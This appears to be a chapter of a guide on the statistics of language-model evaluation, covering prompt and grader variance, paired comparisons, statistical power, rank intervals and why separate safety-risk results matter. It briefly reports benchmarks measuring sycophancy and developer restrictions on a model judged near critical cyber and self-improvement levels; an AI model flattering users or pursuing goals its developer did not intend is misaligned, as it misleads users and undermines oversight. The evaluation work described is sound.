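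The evaluator then runs every prompt on the same items and calculates the standard deviation of the scores. This figure is slightly too large because scores would vary between runs even if the prompts were equally good. The general correction, given in Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability*, is to subtract the average squared standard error from the observed variance. Model A's score has a run-to-run standard error of 0.77 points, so an observed standard deviation of 2.0 between prompts becomes √(2.0² − 0.77²) = 1.8.

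A standard deviation calculated from a few prompts is itself very uncertain. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the observed standard deviation is 2.0, the 95% interval for the true value is:

| Prompts tested | Interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 to 5.7 |
| 10 | 1.4 to 3.7 |
| 40 | 1.6 to 2.6 |

To allow for this, the evaluator should replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the *t* distribution. For ten prompts the multiplier is 2.26, which widens the margin from 1.2 points to 1.4. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen caution that their estimates of the spread have non-trivial uncertainty even with about 40 prompts per task.

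### How much wording matters

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tested six small embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. Across 11 tasks, the median standard deviation between prompts was 2–6% of the model's average score, but for some combinations of model and task it was 30–45%.

They then ranked the models by Borda count under different choices of prompt. Each of the six could reach first place if it got its best prompt on every task and its rivals got their worst, even bge-small, which came last with the default prompts. This is an upper limit on manipulation, because one party would have to control every model's prompts. On the public leaderboard, a developer can choose prompts only for its own model. Under that restriction, bge-large rose from fifth to third.

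Rigid scoring can greatly exaggerate the effect of wording. Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. On the multiple-choice tests, the conventional method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options, without using the model's reply. Under this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 28 points across the templates. When a second model checked the replies against the answer key, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

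The rankings also became more stable. Hua and colleagues measured the *rank correlation* between templates, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92. This improvement doesn't require a model grader. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a program that recognises equivalent expressions gave almost the same rank correlation as the model grader (0.96 for both).

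But individual answers can change even when the average is stable. Hua and colleagues also had people mark replies to 300 questions, each asked with all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, and 48% of those from GPQA-Diamond, the reply was correct under some templates and wrong under others, but these changes largely cancel in the average.

For well-graded questions with short answers, changing the prompt seems to have a fairly small effect on the average score. In Messing's MMLU test, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four comparable prompts. But the effect can vary a lot between models. *RELIABLEEVAL* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) varied the instructions and the order, labels and spacing of the options on MMLU. The standard deviation between prompts was about 1.5 points or less for four of the five models, but 5.6 points for the fifth. An evaluator who finds an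 outlier like this should read some of the failed replies before concluding that the model is fragile.

### Graders

Replacing a rigid program with a model grader adds another source of variation, because the wording of the grader's prompt can affect its grades. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this effect on their 25 graders by rewording the instructions. They also repeated identical instructions and subtracted the resulting rate of disagreement, to separate the effect of wording from the graders' own randomness.

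| Grading task | Extra verdicts changed by rewording |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1% |
| Deciding whether a statement is true | 5.7% |
| Choosing the response people preferred | 4.5% |
| Choosing the more relevant passage | 3.4% |

These figures are averages over the graders that were reasonably self-consistent. They measure changes in individual verdicts, some of which would cancel out in a benchmark score.

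This is compatible with the stability that Hua and colleagues found, because their grader only had to check replies against an answer key. On ARC-Challenge, replacing a Gemini grader with a GPT one changed no model's average by more than 0.8 points. The graders that Bellibatlu and colleagues studied had to judge truth or quality without a key.

The choice of grader can matter much more than the wording when grading requires judgement. Messing had three models grade 141 replies from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in the graders' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Disagreements about particular replies added 16.7%, and differences in how the graders' scores varied with the grading instructions added 12.4%. Wording on its own contributed less than 0.5%.

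To include graders in the variance formula, the evaluator adds a term for the overall differences between graders, divided by the number of graders, and the corresponding interaction terms. Messing projects that using three graders and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using all five wordings and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as the simplest design and cut the error by only about another 5%. On this benchmark, an evaluator who can afford more grading should add a second and third grader before adding repetitions.

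Averaging can't correct a mistake that all the graders share. If all three treat a vague but harmful answer as safe, their average will be precise but wrong. Only a comparison with human labels would reveal the error.

### Chat interfaces and agent harnesses

Most benchmark scores come from prompts that software sends directly to a model through an API (application programming interface), whereas most people use a chatbot's website or app. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using nine benchmarks of general ability, factual recall, social bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

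The researchers sent each question to both the API and the website within seconds, in a fresh chat with memory turned off, and repeated everything five times. Scores were on average 3.4 points higher through the API. Every system scored higher on average through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 points, but individual results varied much more. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points higher through the API on a sycophancy test, while for some other combinations of system and benchmark, scores were higher through the website.

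The average rank correlation between API and website scores was 0.52. On MMLU, where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, it was only 0.11, and some of the difference between the two rankings is probably due to chance. On a factual recall test with scores from 12% to 63%, it was 0.96. API results therefore seem much more useful for identifying a weak chatbot than for choosing among several good ones.

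Wang and colleagues couldn't reproduce the websites' behaviour by changing the API settings. Adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' hidden instructions reduced the average absolute gap from 6.5 points to 6.4, and changing the sampling settings had no significant effect on accuracy. The companies don't disclose exactly which model version answers on a website, so some of the gap may come from comparing slightly different models. Whatever the cause, someone choosing a chatbot for staff would do best to test it through the website.

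For agents, the harness can matter as much as the prompt. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models under six harnesses. Some models did relatively better under one harness and some under another, and these shifts had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's intervals cover only the variation between repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks. A developer who plans to use a particular harness can test every model with it and ignore the variation between harnesses. Anyone making a claim about the models in general needs to test them under several harnesses, or use an interval that extends nearly seven points either side of the score to account for this variation alone.

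### How many prompts are enough

The number of prompts needed depends on how much scores vary between prompts and how precise the average has to be. Lior and colleagues propose first choosing an acceptable error (they suggest one percentage point) and an acceptable chance of exceeding it (they suggest 10%).

The evaluator assembles a large pool of equivalent prompts and runs one reference model under, for example, 100 of them. For each smaller number $n$, the evaluator draws many random sets of $n$ results and records how far each set's average is from the average of all 100. The evaluator then chooses the smallest $n$ for which 95% of the sets are within the acceptable error, which is slightly stricter than the stated 10% requires. Finally, the evaluator runs every other model under $n$ randomly chosen prompts and publishes the spread of scores as well as the average.

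If the standard deviation between prompts is 2 points, this procedure requires about 15 prompts. Ten prompts would leave a margin of 1.2 points, which is slightly too wide.

The reference run was the most expensive step, at $420 for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with $60 to $100 to test each of the other four models. A much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a safe upper limit on the number of prompts that Llama-3.3-70B needed, so a cheap model may be good enough as the reference. But a reference model whose scores vary little between prompts would lead to too few prompts for a model like the outlier on MMLU, whose scores had a standard deviation of 5.6 points. It therefore makes sense to recalculate the spread for each model after the main test and add prompts where necessary.

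The method is less useful for estimating how much scores vary. Lior and colleagues also require the variance to be accurate to within 0.01, on a scale where a perfect score is 1. The largest variance on MMLU was 0.0031, so even an estimate of zero would meet this requirement. Evaluators who want to know how sensitive a model is to wording need a much tighter limit.

### Consistency across wordings

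Models with the same average over many prompts can differ in how consistent they are from one wording to another, as Models D and E did from run to run. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *REVEALING WHAT BENCHMARK SCORES HIDE*, describe this difference with *accessibility profiles*. The accessibility $A_q$ of a question $q$ is the share of its equivalent wordings that the model answers correctly, and a model's profile is the distribution of these shares over the benchmark. Two summaries follow from it:

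$$\text{Access@}k = E_q\left[1 - (1 - A_q)^k\right], \qquad \text{Reliable@}k = E_q\left[A_q^k\right].$$

They correspond to pass@k (at least one success) and pass^k (all successes), with random wordings in place of repeated runs.

Faghih and colleagues tested more than 20 models on reworded questions from six benchmarks. A model reworded the questions, and other models checked that the meaning hadn't changed. Human annotators agreed with these checks on 97–98% of the pairs they reviewed. For the median model, the result depended on the wording for 37% of questions in MMLU and 55% in TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.

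Some of this could be ordinary run variance, so they also compared answers to different wordings with repeated answers to the same wording. Different wordings led to more disagreement in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 8B switched between right and wrong in 6.6% of repeated answers and 17.2% of answers to different wordings. Rerunning a single prompt would therefore overstate how dependable the model is for people who word their prompts in their own way.

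Among 118 pairs of models whose averages were within two points, Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked the models in opposite orders 53% of the time. This is partly arithmetic, since Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the average. If two models have equal averages, a lead on one of these measures means an equal deficit on the other. The sizes of the gaps are more informative. On MMLU, the averages of Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B differed by no more than 0.1 points, but Llama-3 8B was 10.0 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5.

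*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar standard to leading models. The benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four closely related versions. A model gets credit for a family according to its estimated chance of giving 16 correct answers, four for each version.

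The five best of the 18 models scored 96–98% on a single try. Under the stricter rule, which requires all 16 answers to a question to be right, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, the average would have been only about 60%, so the failures are concentrated in a minority of questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every run, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

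The stricter rule also widens the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try but by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right.

The drop from about 97% to 86% reflects more than sensitivity to wording, because some versions in a family change the picture or the correct answer. Those versions are different questions that need the same skill. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with few failures on the other three. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had failed, so the set doesn't represent easy questions in general. Individual people working without tools made mistakes too, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly.

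### Average, best prompt or worst case

Evaluators with results for several prompts have to decide what to report. Suppose Models A and B complete all 1,000 items in the fictional benchmark under five prompts, the first of which produced their original scores.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Average | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72.0 | 74.0 | 65.0 | 75.0 | 69.0 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 65.0 |
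| Model B | 70.8 | 71.6 | 70.4 | 72.2 | 71.0 | 71.2 | 72.2 | 70.4 |

The models are almost level on average, A leads with its best prompt, and B is well ahead in the worst case.

The average suits a public comparison, or a product whose users write their own requests. It is also the easiest of the three to estimate and the hardest for a developer to manipulate. Messing calculated how much a developer would gain on 4,676 Chatbot Arena match-ups by submitting 27 equally good variants of a model and publishing only the best. The gain was 56 Elo points with one model grader and one wording, but 32 with an average over three graders and five wordings. However, an average depends on which prompts count as plausible. An average over ten wordings that no customer would use can be precise without showing how well the model performs for customers.

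A company that will write one prompt and use it for every request should look at the model's score with the best prompt. This score is also the right measure for tests of dangerous capabilities, where the concern is what a skilled and patient user could get the model to do. An average over prompts would understate the model's ability in both cases.

Comparing models by their best prompts is fair only if each model is tested with the same number of prompts. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across prompts, the best of ten prompts scores about 3.1 points above the average prompt, and the best of 40 about 4.3. A developer that tries 40 prompts on its own model and a single ordinary prompt on a rival's would therefore gain a lead of about 4.3 points even if the two models were equally good.

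The best-scoring prompt can also change with the sample of questions. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, scored 20 prompts on random subsets of two benchmarks with three small models. Even with 200 questions per subset, five subsets produced three to five different winners. They suggest choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound, meaning its average score minus a penalty for uncertainty. This helped in some of the noisier cases and made little difference or did slightly worse in others. Whatever the selection rule, the evaluator should choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another, or the score will include the luck that helped the prompt win.

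The worst case matters when a single failure is costly, for example when an agent issues refunds without supervision. One measure is the lowest score under any one prompt, 65.0 for Model A, which shows how low the score could fall with a poor choice of prompt. Another is the share of items that a model gets right under every prompt, which is lower still and more relevant to someone who can't control how requests are worded. Both figures tend to fall as the evaluator tries more prompts, so they are hard to interpret without knowing how many were tried. A low percentile of the scores across prompts is more stable than the minimum.

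The second definition is better for the cyber-misuse requests because an attacker can reword a refused request as well as repeat it. Model B's 90 refusals under the original prompt are therefore an upper limit on the number of requests it would refuse in every wording.

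## Comparing models and ranking them

Model A leads Model B by 1.2 points, and each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The lead has its own standard error, which depends on both of these and on how similarly the models answer.

### The standard error of a difference

If A and B had taken separate random sets of 1,000 items, the variances of their scores would add up, and the standard error of the difference would be

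$$\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2} = \sqrt{1.42^2 + 1.44^2} = 2.0 \text{ points}.$$

A's lead would then be 1.2 points plus or minus 4.0.

But A and B took the same items. If the benchmark happens to contain unusually many hard items, both scores fall and the difference barely changes. To take account of this, the evaluator subtracts B's mark $b_i$ from A's mark $a_i$ on every item and treats the differences $d_i = a_i - b_i$ as the data. Their variance is

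$$\text{Var}(d) = \text{Var}(a) + \text{Var}(b) - 2\,\text{Cov}(a, b).$$

Dividing by the number of items and taking the square root gives the paired standard error, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' marks:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls from 2.0 points to 1.4. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from −1.6 to 4.0 points, so the evaluator still can't tell which model is better. If the items come in groups, Miller recommends applying the clustered formula to the differences.

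When answers are marked right or wrong, only the items on which the models disagree affect the comparison. With a correlation of 0.5, A and B disagree on about 204 items. Only A is right on 108 of these, and only B is right on the other 96. The *sign test* treats each disagreement as a coin toss. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen more than 40% of the time.

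No pattern of item results could make this lead significant. The models' results differ by 60 items on coding, 18 on science and 30 on refusals, so they must disagree on at least 108 items. The 12-item lead is therefore at most 12/√108 = 1.15 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96.

If the slices count equally, however, B leads by 8.7 points with a standard error of about 2.5 points even without pairing, so the lead is clearly significant.

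### Why repeated runs help more in comparisons

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, which first appeared in December 2025, Sida Wang of Meta compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and settings. For most benchmarks, Wang found a simple rule of thumb for models with similar scores:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} \approx \text{SE}_A.$$

The paired formula gives this result when the two standard errors are equal and the correlation is 0.5. A reader who knows only a model's accuracy and the number of items can therefore estimate the uncertainty of a comparison. This estimate is less accurate on multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guessing, because their marks are closer to independent.

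Wang explains the rule with a model in which both systems have the same chance of solving any given item, and most of those chances are close to 0 or 1. Half the variance of a single mark is question variance and half is run variance. Pairing cancels the question variance, because an item is equally hard for both systems. Each system's run variance remains, and together they equal the variance of one mark.

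Repeating runs is more useful for comparing models on the same questions than for estimating a single model's interval, because pairing reduces the question variance. Some question variance remains because different questions are hard for different models, but Wang found that run variance was usually the larger part of what remained.

HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, illustrates the combined effect of the two steps. The figures are for models that solve about half the problems.

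| Method | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

For Model A, the run variance was about 0.06. If Model B's is the same, the paired variance of 0.204 consists of 0.12 from runs and 0.084 from questions. Five runs of each model would then reduce the standard error of the difference by 27%, from 1.43 points to 1.04, but would reduce the standard error of A's score by only 13%.

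Pairing helps most when the models are closely related. Wang describes two versions of a coding model that started from the same checkpoint (a saved stage of training) and were then trained differently. One scored higher on SWE-bench Verified throughout, but the difference was not meaningful in an unpaired analysis. With pairing, the gap was 1.7 standard errors, and also averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

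With enough runs, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant if it is consistent. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true/false questions correctly, and another has a 61% chance. Enough runs would show that the second model is better, but a user who took the majority answer from many attempts would get nearly every question right with either. The evaluator has to decide separately how large a gap matters.

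### The smallest detectable difference

If the significance threshold is 1.96 standard errors and the true gap between two models is the same size, a test will miss the gap about half the time, because the observed gap is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it. The chance of detecting a true gap is the test's *power*. Evaluators usually aim for 80% power, which requires a true gap of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

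Suppose the paired differences have question variance $V_q$, the two models' run variances add up to $V_r$, and each model makes $K$ runs. Miller's formula for the number of items needed to detect a gap $\delta$ is then

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(V_q + V_r/K)}{\delta^2}.$$

The table applies it to Models A and B.

| Design | Items needed to detect a 2-point gap | Smallest gap detectable with 1,000 items |
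|---|---|---|
| Different items, one run | 8,000 | 5.7 points |
| Same items, one run | 4,000 | 4.0 points |
| Same items, five runs | 2,100 | 2.9 points |
| Same items, unlimited runs | 1,650 | 2.6 points |

Many benchmarks are much too small to reliably detect small differences between models. In an example with 198 items, the size of GPQA-Diamond, Miller finds that running each model ten times instead of once would reduce the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. A buyer can learn very little from a difference of a point or two between leading models on such a benchmark.

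Published thresholds can also understate how large a true gap must be to be detected reliably. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a benchmark of 899 items, reports that gaps below roughly two points can't be resolved at the 95% level. Two points is the observed gap needed for significance, but the true gap would have to be about 2.9 points to give an 80% chance of observing one that large.

Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. If A is truly 1.2 points better than B, a single run on 1,000 items has about a 13% chance of showing a significant lead for A. That lead would have to be at least 2.8 points, more than twice the true one. If a developer tried many small changes to a model and kept the significant ones, those changes would probably help less than the tests suggested.

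### Error bars on a chart

Readers often compare two models by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. A's interval runs from 69.2% to 74.8% and B's from 68.0% to 73.6%, so they do. This check is much stricter than a proper test of the difference:

| Check | Gap needed, in standard errors of one score | Gap needed for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| The 95% intervals don't overlap | 3.92 | 5.6 points |
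| Unpaired test | 2.77 | 4.0 points |
| Paired test, correlation 0.5 | 1.96 | 2.8 points |

If two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant, because its standard error cannot exceed the sum of the two models' standard errors. But if they overlap, the difference may still be significant. Arawjo (2026) points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that two intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006. *Contrasting Diversity Values*, an ecology paper, found in simulations that checking 84% intervals for overlap comes closest to an unpaired test at the 5% level.

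AI companies often draw error bars of one standard error. Arawjo objects that readers treat a gap between such bars as near certainty that the models differ. The objection is good if the models were tested on different items, because bars that just touch then correspond to a p-value of 0.16. But if the models were tested on the same items and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the p-value is just under 0.05. Readers need to know this correlation to interpret the bars, and the chart doesn't show it.

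A single error bar per model also cannot be right for every pair. Suppose two developers each have two models, and all four score about 70% on 1,000 items. The correlation between marks is 0.9 for models from the same developer and 0.4 for models from different developers. The smallest significant gap is then 1.3 points within a developer and 3.1 points between developers. For the overlap check to match the test, the half-lengths of any two models' bars must add up to the smallest significant gap for that pair. The four half-lengths would therefore have to total 2.5 points if we pair the models within developers and 6.2 points if we pair them across developers, which is impossible because they are the same four bars.

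Some leaderboards avoid the problem by comparing every model with one reference model, or by combining all the comparisons into an Elo rating. Wang notes that both methods lose information specific to each pair. A single error bar works fairly well when the correlations are similar for all pairs. Otherwise, a grid showing the difference and standard error for each pair is more reliable, though harder to read.

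### Many models and one winner

A leaderboard with $M$ models has $M(M-1)/2$ pairs, so 20 models give 190 pairs. If all 20 were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce an average of 9.5 false differences.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For 190 pairs, this raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 3.65. On a benchmark like the fictional one, a gap would have to reach 5.2 points instead of 2.8 to be significant. *Holm's method* gives the same protection against any false difference and is never stricter. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/190, the next with 0.05/189 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

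*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies Holm's correction for multiple comparisons to nine models on the 14,042 test questions of MMLU. The correction covers all 36 pairs because unreported comparisons can also produce false results. Three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking are not significant, including one of 1.3 points. The intervals were calculated from published totals rather than results for each question, so a paired analysis might find some of these gaps significant.

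Picking the top model also biases its score upward, just as publishing the best of several runs does. Suppose 20 equally good models each take the fictional benchmark, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two. Luck alone would put the top model about 1.9 points above the group's average, and the gap between first and last would average 3.7 points. The top model's ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for this selection. If fresh items are available, the simplest remedy is to retest the top few models on them and use only the new scores.

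### Intervals for ranks

A model's true rank is one plus the number of models that are truly better. Since nobody knows the true scores, an evaluator can give a range of ranks instead. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build this range from corrected tests of all the pairs. With rank 1 as the best, it runs from

$$1 + (\text{models significantly better}) \quad \text{to} \quad M - (\text{models significantly worse}).$$

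If 3 of 20 models are significantly better than a given model and 10 are significantly worse, its rank is between 4 and 10.

A 95% guarantee can apply to each model's range separately or to all the ranges at once. A separate guarantee suits a reader who decided in advance which model to look at. A reader who picks a winner from the table needs a joint guarantee, which makes the ranges wider.

Resampling the items and recording how each model's rank varies can produce ranges that miss the true ranks too often when models are tied, because this method treats a chance gap between tied models as real. In simulations for Neuhof and Benjamini's *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), the resampled ranges contained the true ranks 98% of the time without ties but only 66% of the time with them. Ranges built from paired tests contained the true ranks at least 98% of the time in both cases.

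The width of the ranges also depends on what the evaluator counts as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini analysed 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 prompts. Each model had a single rank when every answer counted as an observation, but when each subject counted as one, the ranges overlapped and three models could have been fourth. The second analysis is the relevant one for a buyer whose work involves subjects outside the benchmark.

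Even the definite ranks partly reflected very small differences. When Neuhof and Benjamini ranked one model above another only if it was more than two points better, the ranges overlapped in every version of the analysis.

These ranges are valid only if the evaluator calculates them once, after a number of items fixed in advance. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked the ranking 200 times as results arrived. Methods designed to make a false statement in at most 5% of evaluations did so in 30–51%. Stopping a test as soon as the lead looks clear makes this worse, because a lead often looks clear just when chance has inflated it.

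Their alternative works like a series of bets. For each ordered pair of models, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit and bets part of their wealth on every new item, backing the first model to outscore the second. If the first model isn't better, the bets are at best fair, so the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. An evaluator can therefore check the wealth after every item and stop at any time. With 20 models and a Bonferroni correction over all 380 ordered pairs, the required wealth rises to 7,600 units. Khosravi and Huo lower this threshold for some pairs by using results against third models. The items must come in random order, and the list of models must be fixed in advance, which is awkward for a public leaderboard that keeps adding models.

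The evidence often supports a leading group but no order within it. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 combinations of model and harness on 77 game-development tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scored 72.5%, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code 71.8% and Grok 4.5 in Grok Build 71.2%. The paper also resampled the tasks 100,000 times, keeping the mix of categories the same. The leader came first in only 32% of the samples, but one of these three came first in 80%. These percentages aren't probabilities that a system is the best, and they don't account for changes of prompt or evaluator.

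*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* has a much clearer leader. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first in 94% of random samples containing half the items. This is a fair test of its lead, because scores on half the items vary around the full score about as much as scores on a new benchmark of the original size would vary around the true score. The paper also reports that Gemini stayed first in essentially all samples containing 90% of the items, but those samples are too similar to the full benchmark to test the lead well.

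On the game-development tasks, someone choosing among the top three models could reasonably ignore their order and compare prices. Grok 4.5 cost about $8 per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about $25, and their scores differed by 1.3 points.

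## Reporting results by task, group and risk

Model A's 1.2-point lead over Model B could easily be chance, but the two models clearly differ on the cyber-misuse requests. A refused 60 of the 100 and B refused 90. The standard error of that gap is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 5.7 points, so the 30-point gap is about five standard errors. Comparing the models request by request couldn't overturn this. They can disagree on at most 50 requests (40 that only B refused and 10 that only A refused), and even then the gap would be 30/√50 = 4.2 standard errors.

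Nobody could work this out from the totals. A model could score 72.0% while refusing all 100 misuse requests, if it got 620 of the other 900 items right, or while refusing none, if it got 720 right. More generally, if a slice has weight $w$ in a total score $S$, the slice's own score $x$ can be anything from 0 to 1 that satisfies

$$\frac{S - (1 - w)}{w} \le x \le \frac{S}{w}.$$

When the total is 72%, a slice with 28% of the weight or less can have any score at all.

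Averages over languages or groups of users can hide just as much. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a multilingual test with about 400 questions in each of 16 languages. If a model that scored 80% in every language dropped to 50% in Yoruba, its average would fall by only 1.9 points, even though its Yoruba score would fall by more than ten standard errors.

Publishing category scores beside the total restores some detail, but each category score is also an average. Raschka (2026) lists Mistral Large 4's score in the General category of the Artificial Analysis index as 31.7. A fifth of that category measures how well a model avoids making up answers. A model could score 31.7 by making up an answer whenever it didn't know one and averaging 39.6% on the rest of the category, or by never making one up and averaging only 14.6% on the rest. That difference would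 matter a great deal to a law firm choosing a model.

Even the average for a single task doesn't show how failures are spread across its questions. NIST describes two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. One has word problems about small tables, and the other involves judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models' results on each question were more consistent in the table task than in the logic task, but they varied more between questions. An evaluator could therefore learn more from a list of the table questions that models keep failing than from a similar list for the logic task.

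### Winning every slice and losing the total

A total can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose two more fictional models, F and G, each complete 500 items, but F gets mostly hard items and G mostly easy ones.

| | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 90 of 100 (90%) | 340 of 400 (85%) |
| Hard items | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All items | 290 of 500 (58%) | 380 of 500 (76%) |

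F scores higher than G on both easy and hard items but 18 points lower overall, which is an example of *Simpson's paradox*. F would have scored 82% with G's mix of items, and G would have scored 49% with F's.

The reversal can't happen if both models take the same items with the same weights, because the overall lead is then a weighted average of the slice leads. Evaluators rarely plan to score models on different items, but it happens in several ways, such as when they exclude missing outputs. Suppose F and G both attempt 400 easy and 400 hard items, and G times out on 300 of the hard ones. If the evaluator excludes those 300 items from G's score, G scores 380 / 500 = 76%, while F scores 560 / 800 = 70%.

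A company's own records can be misleading for a similar reason. If staff send routine requests to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive model, the cheap model may well have the higher success rate.

Missing scores can also leave models with different mixes of tests. The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. The tracker has 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Gemini 4 Neon.

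Computing both totals with the same slice weights corrects for the unequal mix of items. If easy and hard items count equally, F scores 70% and G scores 62.5%. The evaluator should define the slices by properties of the items, such as difficulty or language, and never by the model's behavior. If one agent writes long replies only when a task is hard and another always writes them, comparing the two on "tasks with long replies" creates an unequal mix, because the first is scored only on hard tasks and the second on all tasks.

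### Why risks need separate results

An average of capabilities is a reasonable summary for some buyers, since a model that is strong at coding and mediocre at science may be more useful overall than one that is average at both. Harms don't offset each other this way. Refusing ten more requests about chemical weapons doesn't reduce the harm from a cyberattack that the model helped to plan.

Developers also apply different thresholds and safeguards to different risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, rates each model separately for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels, High and Critical, each tied to specific commitments. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 Astra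 and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, but rates only Astra High for self-improvement.

If High counted as 1 and Critical as 2, Astra's three ratings would average 1.33. A model rated Critical for biological and chemical capabilities and High for the other two would get the same average, although it would need quite different safeguards.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, explained that a High biological and chemical rating triggered security controls and, for external release, safeguards against misuse. Only the cybersecurity category triggered safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend). The commentary also noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical ratings.

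In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, restricted Astra's network access and paused internal work with the model that didn't meet the new security requirements. It took these steps because of the cyber risk alone, and an average across three risks might have been too low to trigger them.

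The wording "cannot rule out" shows that OpenAI acted on how dangerous the model might be, before its tests had settled the question. An average of best estimates does not show how dangerous a model might be at most.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate capability section for each of the three risks. Each section separates evaluations that inform a threshold decision from those that are only informational. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate threat models and conclusions for cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI singles out the same four risks and calls for companies to set criteria for accepting each risk they identify.

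AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives each system an overall grade and a grade on each of 12 hazards. The grades compare the system's rate of unsafe replies with that of a reference system. A "Very Good" system gives less than half as many unsafe replies as the reference, while a "Fair" one gives between 1.5 and three times as many. Suppose the reference is equally unsafe on every hazard and the hazards have equal numbers of prompts. A system with 0.3 times the reference rate on eleven hazards and 2.5 times on the twelfth would average 0.48 times the reference rate. Its overall grade would be "Very Good", even though its grade on the twelfth hazard would be "Fair".

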